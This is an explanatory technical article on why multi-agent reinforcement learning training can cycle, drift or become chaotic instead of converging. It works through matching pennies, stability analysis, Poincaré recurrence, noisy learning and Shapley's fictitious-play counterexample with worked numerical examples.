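# Non-convergent learning dynamics in deep reinforcement learning

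## What it means for training to settle

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Developers usually train until improvement levels off, but when several agents learn at the same time, the process may have no final state to settle into. The agents' strategies can circle, repeat or wander for as long as training runs, and the developers keep whichever network the process had reached when they stopped it. Researchers call such training non-convergent. It limits how well anyone can predict a trained system's behaviour from the game it learned to play, and some arguments about AI safety depend on the assumption that training has reached an equilibrium.

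### Policies and updates

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a network that takes in an observation and outputs an action, or a probability for each available action. Its parameters, θ, are the network's weights, often millions. Murphy (2024) defines the goal in *Reinforcement Learning* as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. We denote this expected sum by J(θ).

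Policy-gradient methods climb J directly. They estimate the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest as the weights change, and take a small step along it:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η∇J(θ(t))

Here t counts training steps, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Practical algorithms estimate ∇J from a sample of play, so every step is somewhat noisy. They also add refinements, such as a cap on how far one update may move the policy.

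Value-based methods, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts with policy-based ones, learn a value function and derive the policy from it. An action-value function Q(s, a) estimates the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent then favours the action with the highest estimate. Training repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If a table holds every value exactly and the environment stays the same, this process must settle, because each full sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a three-cell corridor in which a step succeeds with probability 0.8, reaching the far end earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The value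 of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.18V. From a first guess of 0, the estimates run 0.8, 0.944, 0.970 and approach 0.9756. Any other first guess leads to the same limit. Convergence is no longer guaranteed when a neural network replaces the table, and the survey lists instability and divergence among the hazards.

In a competitive game, the environment includes an opponent. Self-play supplies one by training the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. This takes few resources and keeps the opponent at about the right strength, but the problem changes whenever the agent does. Developers often treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply a single-agent algorithm unchanged. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the opponents' policies are frozen but incorrect when all the agents are learning.

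### One objective or several

Suppose a single agent follows the exact gradient of a fixed objective J with a very small learning rate η. Each step changes J by about η|∇J|², which is positive unless the gradient is zero, so J rises whenever the policy changes. This rules out cycles, because J would have to fall for the agent to return to a policy it had left. Mathematicians call a quantity that moves in one direction along every path of a system a Lyapunov function, and here the agent's own objective is one. With large steps, noisy gradients or a shifting objective, J can fall even when there is only one agent.

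Now take two learners with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and objectives J₁ and J₂, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. Each learner climbs its own objective by changing its own parameters. Over one small step J₁ changes by about

η(|∇₁J₁|² + ∇₂J₁ · ∇₂J₂)

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The term |∇₁J₁|² is the first learner's own improvement and is never negative. The other term is the effect of the second learner's step on the first learner's objective, and it can have either sign. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, J₂ = −J₁ and the term becomes −|∇₂J₁|². It can cancel the improvement or outweigh it. Neither objective has to rise, their sum is always zero and so tells us nothing, and in general no other quantity need exist that goes up at every step.

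In a potential game, a single function Φ has slopes that match every player's own gradient, so all the players are in effect climbing Φ together. The simplest example is a team whose members all receive the same payoff. Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, describe learning in such games as ordinary gradient descent on Φ (they minimise losses, so their signs are the reverse of those used here). Gradient play can also converge when the players share no objective. In "monotone" games, it converges to a unique equilibrium with a suitable step size, and the distance to that equilibrium can serve as a Lyapunov function. Garrido-Merchán includes these games in his own catalogue, so he puts it a little too strongly when he calls potential games exactly the class that has a shared scalar, and for that reason the class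 with guarantees.

### Matching pennies

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which learning can fail to settle. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the row player wins 1 and the column player loses 1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed.

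No pair of deterministic actions is stable here. If both players show heads, the column player does better by switching to tails. The row player then does better by switching to tails too. Next, the column player does better by going back to heads, and so does the row player, which returns both to where they started. Garrido-Merchán notes that an algorithm that can represent only deterministic policies will cycle through these four combinations for as long as it trains.

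A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Let p be the probability that the row player shows heads and q the probability that the column player does. The row player's expected payoff is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). At p = q = ½ this payoff is zero, and it stays zero if only one player changes its probability. This pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. It is the game's only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, but his theorem does not establish whether players who start elsewhere will reach one by learning.

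Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium play by how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than at equilibrium. A row player who shows heads with probability 0.6 loses 0.2 a round to an opponent who always shows tails. One who always shows heads loses 1, the maximum. Regret measures how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If the column player shows heads in seven rounds out of ten and the row player breaks even, showing heads every time would have earned the row player 7 − 3 = 4, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. A no-regret learning rule drives regret per round to zero or below in the long run against any opponent.

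Regret is measured over a whole history of play, so low regret is weak evidence about the strategy a learner holds at the end. The last iterate is the strategy or network held at the final training step, which is normally what developers deploy. The time average is the average of all the strategies held during training. Garrido-Merchán shows how much the two can differ by running fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, on matching pennies. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will choose actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays a best response. The players keep switching actions, in runs of increasing length. After 20,000 steps each player had shown heads with frequency 0.5025, so the time average had an exploitability of only 0.005. The last iterate had an exploitability of 1, because at every step it is a single definite action.

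Using the average requires mixing the policies, for instance by picking a saved network at random before each game or by training another network to imitate the whole history of policies. Averaging the networks' weights does not carry the same guarantee. The average also does not converge in every game. Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample for fictitious play in 1964.

### Fixed points and stability

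A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. For gradient learners with unconstrained strategies, it is a point where every player's own gradient is zero. Training that starts exactly there stays there, but real runs never do, so whether training settles there depends on how small displacements evolve. If every small enough displacement eventually decays to zero, the point is locally stable and nearby runs converge to it. If some small displacements grow, training will leave the point, even though it may be an equilibrium.

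The standard test uses the Jacobian M of the players' combined gradients, g(θ) = (∇₁J₁, ∇₂J₂), at the fixed point. M contains the derivative of every entry of g with respect to every parameter, so it describes how a small displacement changes the direction in which each player moves. The real parts of its eigenvalues give the rates at which displacements grow, and the imaginary parts give the rates at which they rotate.

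Theorists often idealise training as continuous motion, with infinitely small steps. A displacement δ from the fixed point then follows dδ/dt = Mδ. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of M has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive one. If the largest real part is zero, the linear approximation does not determine whether the point is stable, as Mahesh and colleagues note.

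Actual training moves in steps of finite size, so the displacement follows δ(t+1) = (I + ηM)δ(t), where I is the identity matrix. The fixed point is stable if the spectral radius of I + ηM, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves a test of this form for a more elaborate learning rule, after restricting attention to displacements that keep the probabilities summing to one. *Native quantum games from interacting discrete-time quantum walks* (2026) gives the same condition as above for plain gradient ascent by two players, and adds that it reduces to the continuous one for small learning rates. An eigenvalue λ of M becomes 1 + ηλ, whose absolute value is below 1 exactly when η < −2Re(λ)/|λ|². A small enough learning rate therefore meets this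 condition if the real part of λ is negative, but no learning rate does if the real part is zero.

Matching pennies is such a case. The row player's gradient is 4(q − ½) and the column player's is −4(p − ½), so M has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0) and eigenvalues ±4i. The continuous test is inconclusive because the real parts are zero. The discrete test gives an absolute value of √(1 + 16η²), which exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate, so plain gradient ascent moves away from the equilibrium. The same difficulty arises at mixed equilibria in other games. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) observes that the blocks of the matrix describing each player's effect on its own gradient are zero, since a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and the best case for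 a gradient learner is that they are purely imaginary.

Being an equilibrium and being stable are thus separate properties. Mahesh and colleagues explain that whether a point is a local Nash equilibrium depends only on each player's own block of the matrix M, while stability depends on all of M, including the cross-effects. They cite earlier work in which gradient play settles at points that are not Nash equilibria, and in which a Nash equilibrium is a saddle, attracting runs from some directions and repelling them along others. Even after a run has visibly come to rest, confirming that it found an equilibrium therefore requires a separate check.

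### What an observer of the run would see

The stability of a fixed point describes only how a system behaves near that point. If a run starts far away or has no stable point to reach, its possible long-run behaviour depends partly on the number of dimensions. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, recall the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which says that a two-dimensional system can only approach a fixed point or some kind of cycle in the long run. A game with two players and two actions each is two-dimensional, since p and q describe its state completely. Chaos becomes possible in three or more dimensions. The theorem applies to continuous motion, however, and a discrete update with a large enough step can be chaotic even in one dimension.

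| Long-run behaviour | What the strategies do | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Come to rest | Reward and exploitability go flat, and successive checkpoints play alike |
| Neutral orbit | Go round a closed loop whose size depends on the starting point | A steady oscillation; other starting weights give a larger or smaller one, and a disturbance changes its size for good |
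| Limit cycle (stable) | Approach one isolated closed loop from many starting points | A steady oscillation; different runs end in the same rhythm, which returns after a disturbance |
| Heteroclinic cycle | Pass close to one fixed point after another, along paths that connect them | Long plateaus with abrupt changes of strategy between them; if the cycle is attracting, each plateau outlasts the one before and looks more like convergence |
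| Chaos | Stay within bounds without repeating, while nearby paths separate exponentially | Irregular swings without end; two runs with almost identical starting weights soon hold unrelated strategies |
| Chaotic transient | Move chaotically for a finite time, then settle into something simpler | The same irregular swings, then calm; a short record may look just like lasting chaos |

Researchers have found chaos in simple learning rules, even when the game is rock-paper-scissors. Sampling noise also makes training curves irregular, so an irregular curve does not prove chaos. A better test is to repeat the run with the same random numbers and a tiny change in the starting weights, then measure how fast the two runs diverge. The average exponential rate of divergence is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value indicates sensitive dependence on the starting weights.

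The curve developers watch most, reward against training step, is a poor guide to which row of the table a run belongs in. Garrido-Merchán describes a limit cycle as a run whose return curve is flat while its policy rotates. That is exactly right when an agent plays its current self at a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, because the expected reward is always zero. With two separate learners on matching pennies, the reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which swings above and below zero as the strategies rotate, though a smoothed plot will flatten the swings. Exploitability would show the difference. It is quick to calculate in a small game, but for a neural network in a large game, developers have to train a new opponent against the frozen policy. If that opponent is weak, they will underestimate how exploitable the policy is.

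### Training paths and finished policies

Two other literatures also use the terms "chaos" and "cycles", but for things that happen after training. So far, "learning dynamics" has meant how the weights or strategies change from one update to the next. Those changes stop when the weights are frozen, so any motion that continues comes from the trained policy and its environment.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a finished policy behaves in its environment. They trained three algorithms on seven simulated control tasks and then perturbed the state of the simulated body. In one test they changed the initial torso angle of a walking figure by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The trajectories differed markedly after 50 steps, and so did the total reward. On the four harder tasks, all three algorithms produced policies with positive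 Lyapunov exponents, while the same bodies had an exponent of zero when no policy controlled them. These results do not imply that training failed to converge, and Young and Pugeault distinguish their question from the effect of perturbing a policy's parameters during training. However, they cite a proof that when the exponent exceeds −ln γ (about 0.01 per step for γ = 0.99), the objective becomes a fractal function, so a single policy update can change the total reward substantially.

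Cycles also occur inside recurrent policies, which are networks that carry a memory, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent architectures on mazes and video games, using two training methods. They then ran the trained policies on repeated episodes of the same task without resetting the hidden state. The hidden state settled into a closed loop, or limit cycle, and returned to it after a disturbance. Nearby trajectories converged in the trained networks but diverged in randomly initialised ones. Li and colleagues think these limit cycles partly explain why recurrent policies are robust, so in their setting a cycle is a sign that learning has gone well.

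## Why opposed objectives make learning go in circles

In matching pennies, the row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If we write y for 2p − 1 and x for 2q − 1, and let both take any real value instead of stopping at ±1, the game becomes f(x, y) = xy. One player chooses x to minimize f, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because whenever one number differs from 0, the player who controls the other can gain by changing it.

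Suppose both players follow their own gradients in continuous time:

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x

Then x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2yx = 0, so the players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium and circle it once every 2π units of time. As in matching pennies with deterministic actions, each player's correct response gives the other a reason to move.

If both players instead take finite steps at the same time, then

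x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t),  y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t)

and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, 100 steps take the players about one and a half times round. By then the squared distance has grown 2.70 times and the distance itself 1.64 times. Each step follows the tangent to the circle, and a tangent always leads outside.

A smaller learning rate slows the escape. With η = 0.01, covering the same ground takes 1,000 steps and the distance grows by only 5%, but it still grows without limit if training continues. If the rate instead shrinks over time, with η = 1/t at step t, the distance levels off at 1.92 times its starting value. The circling keeps slowing but never stops, because the steps 1/t add up to infinity.

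Many training loops update two networks in turn, so that y responds to the new value of x. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, and for any step size η below 2 the players move around an ellipse without converging to the equilibrium or diverging from it. They need a correction such as extragradient to spiral inwards.

### Rotation and the Jacobian

The Jacobian M of the players' combined gradients has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) here, and its eigenvalues are ±i. Matching pennies had eigenvalues ±4i, so it rotates in the same way but four times as fast. The rotation comes entirely from the opposite signs of the two off-diagonal entries. If both players were maximising xy, the rows would be (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the eigenvalues would be 1 and −1. From almost any start, the players would then move towards the line x = y and diverge along it without rotating.

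Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part S = ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ), where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) uses this split to define two kinds of game. In a potential game, A is zero everywhere because M contains the second derivatives of the shared function Φ, which form a symmetric matrix. In a Hamiltonian game, S is zero everywhere. The name comes from the mechanics of frictionless systems, whose energy stays constant. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that standard gradient descent converges in potential games but may not in Hamiltonian ones.

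Near a fixed point, the squared length of a displacement δ changes at the rate 2δᵀMδ. The antisymmetric part A of M contributes nothing to this rate because δᵀAδ = 0, so it moves the players at right angles to the displacement. Only the symmetric part S can move them closer to the fixed point or further away. In a zero-sum game, the cross-effects between the players are always antisymmetric, so S comes entirely from the curvature of each player's objective in its own parameters. The payoffs have no such curvature at an interior mixed equilibrium, so the players only rotate around it.

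Adding a little curvature, (a/2)(x² − y²), to xy damps the rotation by pulling each player towards 0 regardless of what the other does. The eigenvalues become −a ± i, so in continuous time any positive a makes the players spiral inwards. With simultaneous steps, they spiral inwards only if the learning rate η is below 2a/(1 + a²), which is about 0.198 for a = 0.1 but only 0.02 for a = 0.01. A learning rate of 0.1 would therefore converge for a = 0.1 and diverge for a = 0.01.

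Not every game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian one. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) explains that the Jacobian depends on the coordinates chosen, and that its antisymmetric part need not be the Jacobian of any game. Games with finitely many actions can, however, be split into a potential game and a "harmonic" one. The harmonic class includes two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability.

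### Learning rules for finite games

Gradient steps can push a probability below 0 or above 1, so theorists mostly study rules that keep probabilities valid. Under the replicator dynamics, which began as a model of natural selection, the probability x_a of action a follows

dx_a/dt = x_a(v_a − u)

where v_a is the payoff that a would earn against the opponent's current strategy and u is the learner's own expected payoff. Actions that do better than average gain probability.

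Follow-the-regularized-leader is a broader family of learning rules. The learner scores each action by the total payoff it would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises the expected score minus a penalty h, called the regularizer. Without the penalty, it would switch to whichever action had the highest score. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analyse two choices of h. If h is Σ x_a ln x_a, where x_a is the probability of action a, each probability is proportional to the exponential of its action's score. This gives the replicator dynamics in continuous time and multiplicative weights in discrete steps. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the learner follows a projected gradient rule, and a probability can reach exactly 0.

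In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics keep the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of choosing heads. If the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the product stays at 0.04, and both probabilities swing between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

The constant x² + y² generalizes to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an interior equilibrium x*, summed over both players of a zero-sum game. For one player, the divergence is Σ x*_a ln(x*_a/x_a), which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It rises at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus the payoff its equilibrium strategy would get against the opponent's current strategy. The two players' rates sum to zero. Their current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum, and their equilibrium payoffs cancel because an interior equilibrium strategy gets the same payoff against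 everything the opponent can do.

The divergence goes to infinity as any probability approaches 0, so a constant divergence also keeps play away from the boundary, where some action has zero probability. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) studies a wider setting in which the game itself evolves, and derives a lower bound of exp(−c/x*_a) on each probability, where c depends on the starting point. For the matching pennies orbit above, this bound is 0.04, which is loose because neither player's probabilities fall below 0.2.

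### Why play comes back

When each player has two actions, the orbits are closed loops. More actions add dimensions, so a constant divergence no longer forces a path to close. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader is still Poincaré recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. This means that from almost every starting point, the strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The result holds even if the players use different regularizers.

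The proof uses two facts about score differences, which are each action's score minus the score of a benchmark action. First, their motion preserves volume. A player's score differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so no score difference affects its own rate of change. Liouville's formula then implies that a set of starting points may stretch and fold as it moves, but its volume stays the same. Second, a conserved quantity like the divergence above keeps the score differences bounded.

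Henri Poincaré showed in 1890, while studying the three-body problem, that preserved volume and bounded motion are enough to make almost every starting point return close to where it began. A small ball of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so its images after one unit of time, two units, three and so on all have equal volume. They also lie in a region of finite volume, so some of them must overlap. If the images after 5 and 12 units overlap, running time backwards by 5 units shows that the original ball overlaps its own image after 7 units, which means that some points have come back. By the same reasoning, the images of the points that never come back cannot overlap. These points must therefore have zero total volume, so almost every point in the ball returns. Strategies depend continuously on score differences, so they return too. Boundedness is essential, since a steady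 drift in a straight line also preserves volume but never returns.

The theorem does not limit how long a return takes. In a game with many actions, a small neighbourhood is a tiny share of the available volume, so a return could take far longer than any training run.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that preserving volume also rules out attractors, because a neighbourhood would lose volume as it closed in on one. This excludes a stable interior equilibrium and a stable limit cycle, which needs interests that are only partly opposed. They rewrite the replicator dynamics of symmetric zero-sum games as a system of coupled oscillators. Near an interior equilibrium the coupling becomes weak, and each pair of coordinates moves approximately as x and y do in the game xy. Further out, the coupling can produce chaos.

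For games with no interior equilibrium, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show, under a slightly stronger condition on the regularizers, that the probabilities of actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero. Play then circles among the remaining actions. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses to everything, the players would eventually abandon the fourth action and keep rotating through the other three. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player always uses the same action.

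Recurrence also occurs in networks of players who meet in pairwise zero-sum games. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves recurrence in a setting closer to neural networks, gradient descent-ascent in some games whose objective is neither convex nor concave in the players' parameters. The proof again uses a conserved function and coordinates in which the motion preserves volume. All of these theorems assume continuous time and exact payoffs.

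### Low regret without rest

These learners never settle, but their average regret still goes to zero. Under the replicator dynamics, ln x_a changes at the rate v_a − u, which is also the rate at which the learner accumulates regret for not playing a. Its total regret for not having played a up to time T is therefore ln(x_a(T)/x_a(0)). Since no probability can exceed 1, this total is at most ln(1/x_a(0)) however long play lasts, even if the strategy never converges, so regret per unit of time shrinks like 1/T.

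On the matching pennies orbit that starts at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, total regret never exceeds ln 4 (about 1.39) for the row player or ln 1.6 (about 0.47) for the column player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitabilities of the two time-averaged strategies add up to the sum of the players' average regrets, which here is at most 0.019 after 100 units of time. The row player's current strategy still reaches an exploitability of 0.6 twice in every lap.

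The same thing happens in the game xy. Because y changes at the rate x, the average of x up to time T is (y(T) − y(0))/T. This average shrinks to 0 as T grows, because (x, y) stays on a circle and y is therefore bounded.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, for every regularizer, regret is at most a constant divided by time, whatever the opponents do. They also note that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems can all have equally strong regret guarantees. A proof of low regret therefore cannot establish which of these behaviours an algorithm's strategies will show.

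### Finite steps lead to the boundary

Multiplicative weights is the discrete version of the replicator dynamics. At each step, it multiplies the probability of action a by exp(ηv_a) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. From p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.1, one simultaneous step leaves p unchanged and lowers q to 0.470. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which stays constant at 0.04 in continuous time, falls to 0.03986.

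The loss is tiny, but later steps never recover it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in games with an interior equilibrium the divergence from it never falls, so play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary. Working independently, Cheung showed in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that the divergence rises at each step by at least an amount proportional to how much the payoffs vary across a player's actions. Away from the boundary, that variation is zero only at an equilibrium. If the divergence stayed below some bound, the strategies would stay in a region that excludes both the boundary and the equilibria. The variation would have a positive minimum there, so the divergence would rise by at least a fixed amount per step and eventually exceed the bound. The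 divergence therefore grows without limit, and for any positive threshold, there is a point after which at least one action has a probability below it at every step.

Cheung warns that even a very small step size would not avoid this. The geometry is the same as in the xy game. In terms of scores, each update is a straight step along the tangent to a level surface of a convex function, so it ends on the surface or outside it. Smaller steps land closer to the surface, but the errors accumulate because they all have the same sign.

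The 2018 paper by Bailey and Piliouras also covers decreasing step sizes, different rates for different players, other regularizers, and networks of more than two agents. The conclusion is weaker for rules that can set a probability to exactly 0. According to Cheung, play under these rules comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often but need not converge to it.

Learning near the boundary is hard to describe because, as *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) observes, the divergence is infinite at every boundary point and so cannot distinguish one part of the boundary from another. Cheung partly describes this behavior for two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is interior. If the step size is small enough, there are at least two actions whose probabilities each fall below any chosen positive level and rise back above a fixed level infinitely often. A developer who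 stopped such a run could find a nearly deterministic policy that had looked quite different some time before. In matching pennies, such a policy has an exploitability close to 1.

Regret can stay low even when play diverges from the equilibrium. With a constant step size η, the standard bound on regret per round levels off at roughly 2η instead of vanishing. But in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved that regret per round does vanish for plain gradient descent with a constant step size in zero-sum games with two actions per player. Their proof relies on play diverging from the equilibrium.

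### Noise

Agents in reinforcement learning estimate their payoffs from samples of play, so their estimates contain errors. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) add random shocks to the scores in continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader and show that such errors substantially change the orbits of the strategies instead of averaging out.

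In any game and at any level of noise, every player comes within any chosen distance of a pure strategy in finite time, with probability 1. Players may then move away, but they keep coming close to pure strategies, possibly different ones each time. Under a mild extra condition on the regularizer, play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have none, so noisy learners cannot converge in either game.

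Where the noiseless dynamics would be recurrent, noise breaks the conservation law, and the expected value of the previously conserved quantity rises to infinity. This again happens because of convexity. A random shock to the scores is equally likely to point either way, but a convex function rises more from an uphill shock than it falls from an equal downhill one. In the xy game, independent noise with variance σ² per unit of time in each coordinate makes the expected squared distance from the equilibrium grow by 2σ² per unit of time.

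This drift towards the boundary is an average over many runs. Individual runs may return to the interior, and Cauvin and colleagues stress that play does not necessarily converge to the boundary with probability 1. In two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the expected time to leave any interior region is finite, but the expected time to return to it is infinite. They also show, again under the extra condition, that play does not settle permanently into any smaller set of actions. They compare this behaviour to Brownian motion, the random wandering of a particle in a fluid.

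It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a real training run. The expected waiting time for a nearly pure strategy is finite, but the proven upper bound is exponential, and the true time may be far shorter. For multiplicative weights with two actions, the exponent in the bound grows like 1/ε², where ε is the permitted distance from a pure strategy. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000. The proof also assumes that the noise never dies out in any direction. Sampling noise can violate this assumption, since a player who observes the opponent's actions gets almost no noise once the opponent's strategy is nearly pure. The form of the noise matters too. In an older noisy version of the replicator dynamics, based on players imitating each other, enough noise makes every pure strategy stable in every game, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

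### What a rising curve can mean

A rising training curve normally counts as progress because a single agent's updates raise a fixed objective. Two opposed learners cannot have such an objective if their dynamics are Poincaré recurrent, meaning that their strategies keep returning close to where they started. Any continuous function of the current strategies then keeps returning close to its initial value, so it cannot move steadily in one direction unless it is constant. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues call this the "No Objective" lemma. It also rules out a weaker kind of progress, in which a quantity fluctuates but its low points keep rising.

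A function must be continuous to be a useful measure of skill. If the training path never exactly repeats, each strategy could be scored by the time elapsed since the start of training, and the score would always increase. But almost identical strategies would get very different scores.

Exploitability and the win rate against a fixed opponent are both continuous functions of the current strategies. On the earlier matching pennies orbit, where p swings between 0.2 and 0.8, the row player's expected payoff against an opponent who always shows heads rises from −0.6 to 0.6 over half of each lap and falls back over the other half. If the developers stopped training near the peak, their records would show steady improvement.

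The lemma does not cover quantities that depend on the history of training. For example, the exploitability of the time-averaged strategy can shrink towards zero while the current strategies cycle. The lemma also does not cover multiplicative weights in discrete steps, because those dynamics are not recurrent. Their divergence from equilibrium, which is a continuous function of the current strategies, increases throughout the run.

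Learners can make lasting progress while they still have bad actions to discard, meaning actions that no equilibrium uses. During this phase, the quantity that would otherwise stay constant keeps falling, and a curve that tracks the disappearance of those actions can rise without falling back. In a large game with many poor strategies, this phase might take up most of a training run. The players then go back to circling among the remaining actions, and a win rate that depends on the balance between those actions will rise and fall as the balance shifts.

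## Stable cycles when interests are only partly opposed

Stable limit cycles can appear when the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Disturbances to such a cycle die out, and training settles into the same loop from many starting points. In the neutral orbits of a zero-sum game, by contrast, a disturbance permanently changes the size of the loop.

### How an equilibrium gives way to a cycle

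The simplest model of such a cycle has two variables:

dx/dt = μx − ωy − x(x² + y²)

dy/dt = ωx + μy − y(x² + y²)

The eigenvalues at the fixed point x = y = 0 are μ ± iω, so ω sets the speed of rotation and μ determines whether small displacements grow. In polar coordinates, the distance r from the fixed point satisfies dr/dt = μr − r³, and the angle increases at the constant rate ω.

When μ is negative, r shrinks to 0 as the players spiral into the fixed point. When μ is positive, small displacements grow until the r³ term balances them, and r approaches √μ from every starting point except the fixed point. Small deviations from that radius decay at the rate 2μ. With μ = 0.04 and ω = 1, the loop has radius 0.2, and each lap removes about 40% of any small deviation. A disturbance can still permanently shift the players forwards or backwards along the loop.

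The appearance of a cycle as μ passes through zero is called a Hopf bifurcation. In larger systems, it typically happens when a change in the game or the algorithm gives a complex pair of eigenvalues a positive real part. If the cubic term has the opposite sign, the cycle exists only while μ is negative, and it repels nearby paths. Once μ is positive, no small cycle remains to keep the players nearby, and they move far away.

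Finite steps change a stable cycle without destroying it. If μ = 0.04 and ω = 1, simultaneous updates enlarge the radius from 0.20 to 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.01, and to 0.30 at a learning rate of 0.1. In the game xy, however, the orbits spiral outwards at any constant learning rate.

These equations could describe two gradient learners, one controlling x and the other y. But for positive μ, the fixed point would not be a Nash equilibrium, because each player's objective would curve upwards there and either player could gain by moving away. In continuous time, a Nash equilibrium between two players with one parameter each cannot lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation. Neither player's own curvature is positive at a Nash equilibrium, and the two curvatures add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, so a complex pair cannot have a positive real part. With more parameters, a complex pair can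 have a positive real part if other eigenvalues are negative enough to keep the sum from being positive.

### Shapley's game

In fictitious play, players respond to the frequencies of their opponents' past actions, which are also the time average of play. In two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, these frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's 1964 counterexample, which has three actions per player, they do not. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

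| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to choose the same action as the column player. The column player wants to play 3 against 1, 1 against 2, and 2 against 3. Both want to avoid the three cells where neither gets a payoff. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses every action with probability ⅓ and has an expected payoff of ⅓ per round.

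Suppose both begin by playing 1. The column player earns nothing and eventually switches to 3. The row player then earns nothing and switches to 3 once it has seen enough 3s. The column player next moves to 2 and the row player follows, then the column player moves to 1 and the row player follows, which returns them to the start after six runs of constant play.

Each run lasts longer than the one before because a player switches only when the new evidence outweighs the whole history. Consider the moment when the row player switches from 3 to 2. It has by then seen 2 and 3 equally often. The column player keeps playing 2 for one more run, of length a. It then plays 1 until its 1s have caught up with its 2s, at which point the row player switches to 1. The column player plays 1 for one further run, of length b. It has now played 1 more often than 3 by a + b rounds, so when it moves to 3, the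 row player needs a + b rounds of 3s before it follows. The same reasoning applies to the column player's switches. Apart from ties, every run is therefore as long as the previous run plus the run two before that:

T(k) = T(k − 1) + T(k − 3)

After three runs of length 1, the next runs have lengths 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13 and 19. The ratio between successive run lengths approaches θ ≈ 1.466, the root of θ³ = θ² + 1 that Shapley reported. Each lap of six runs takes about 9.9 (θ⁶) times as long as the previous lap.

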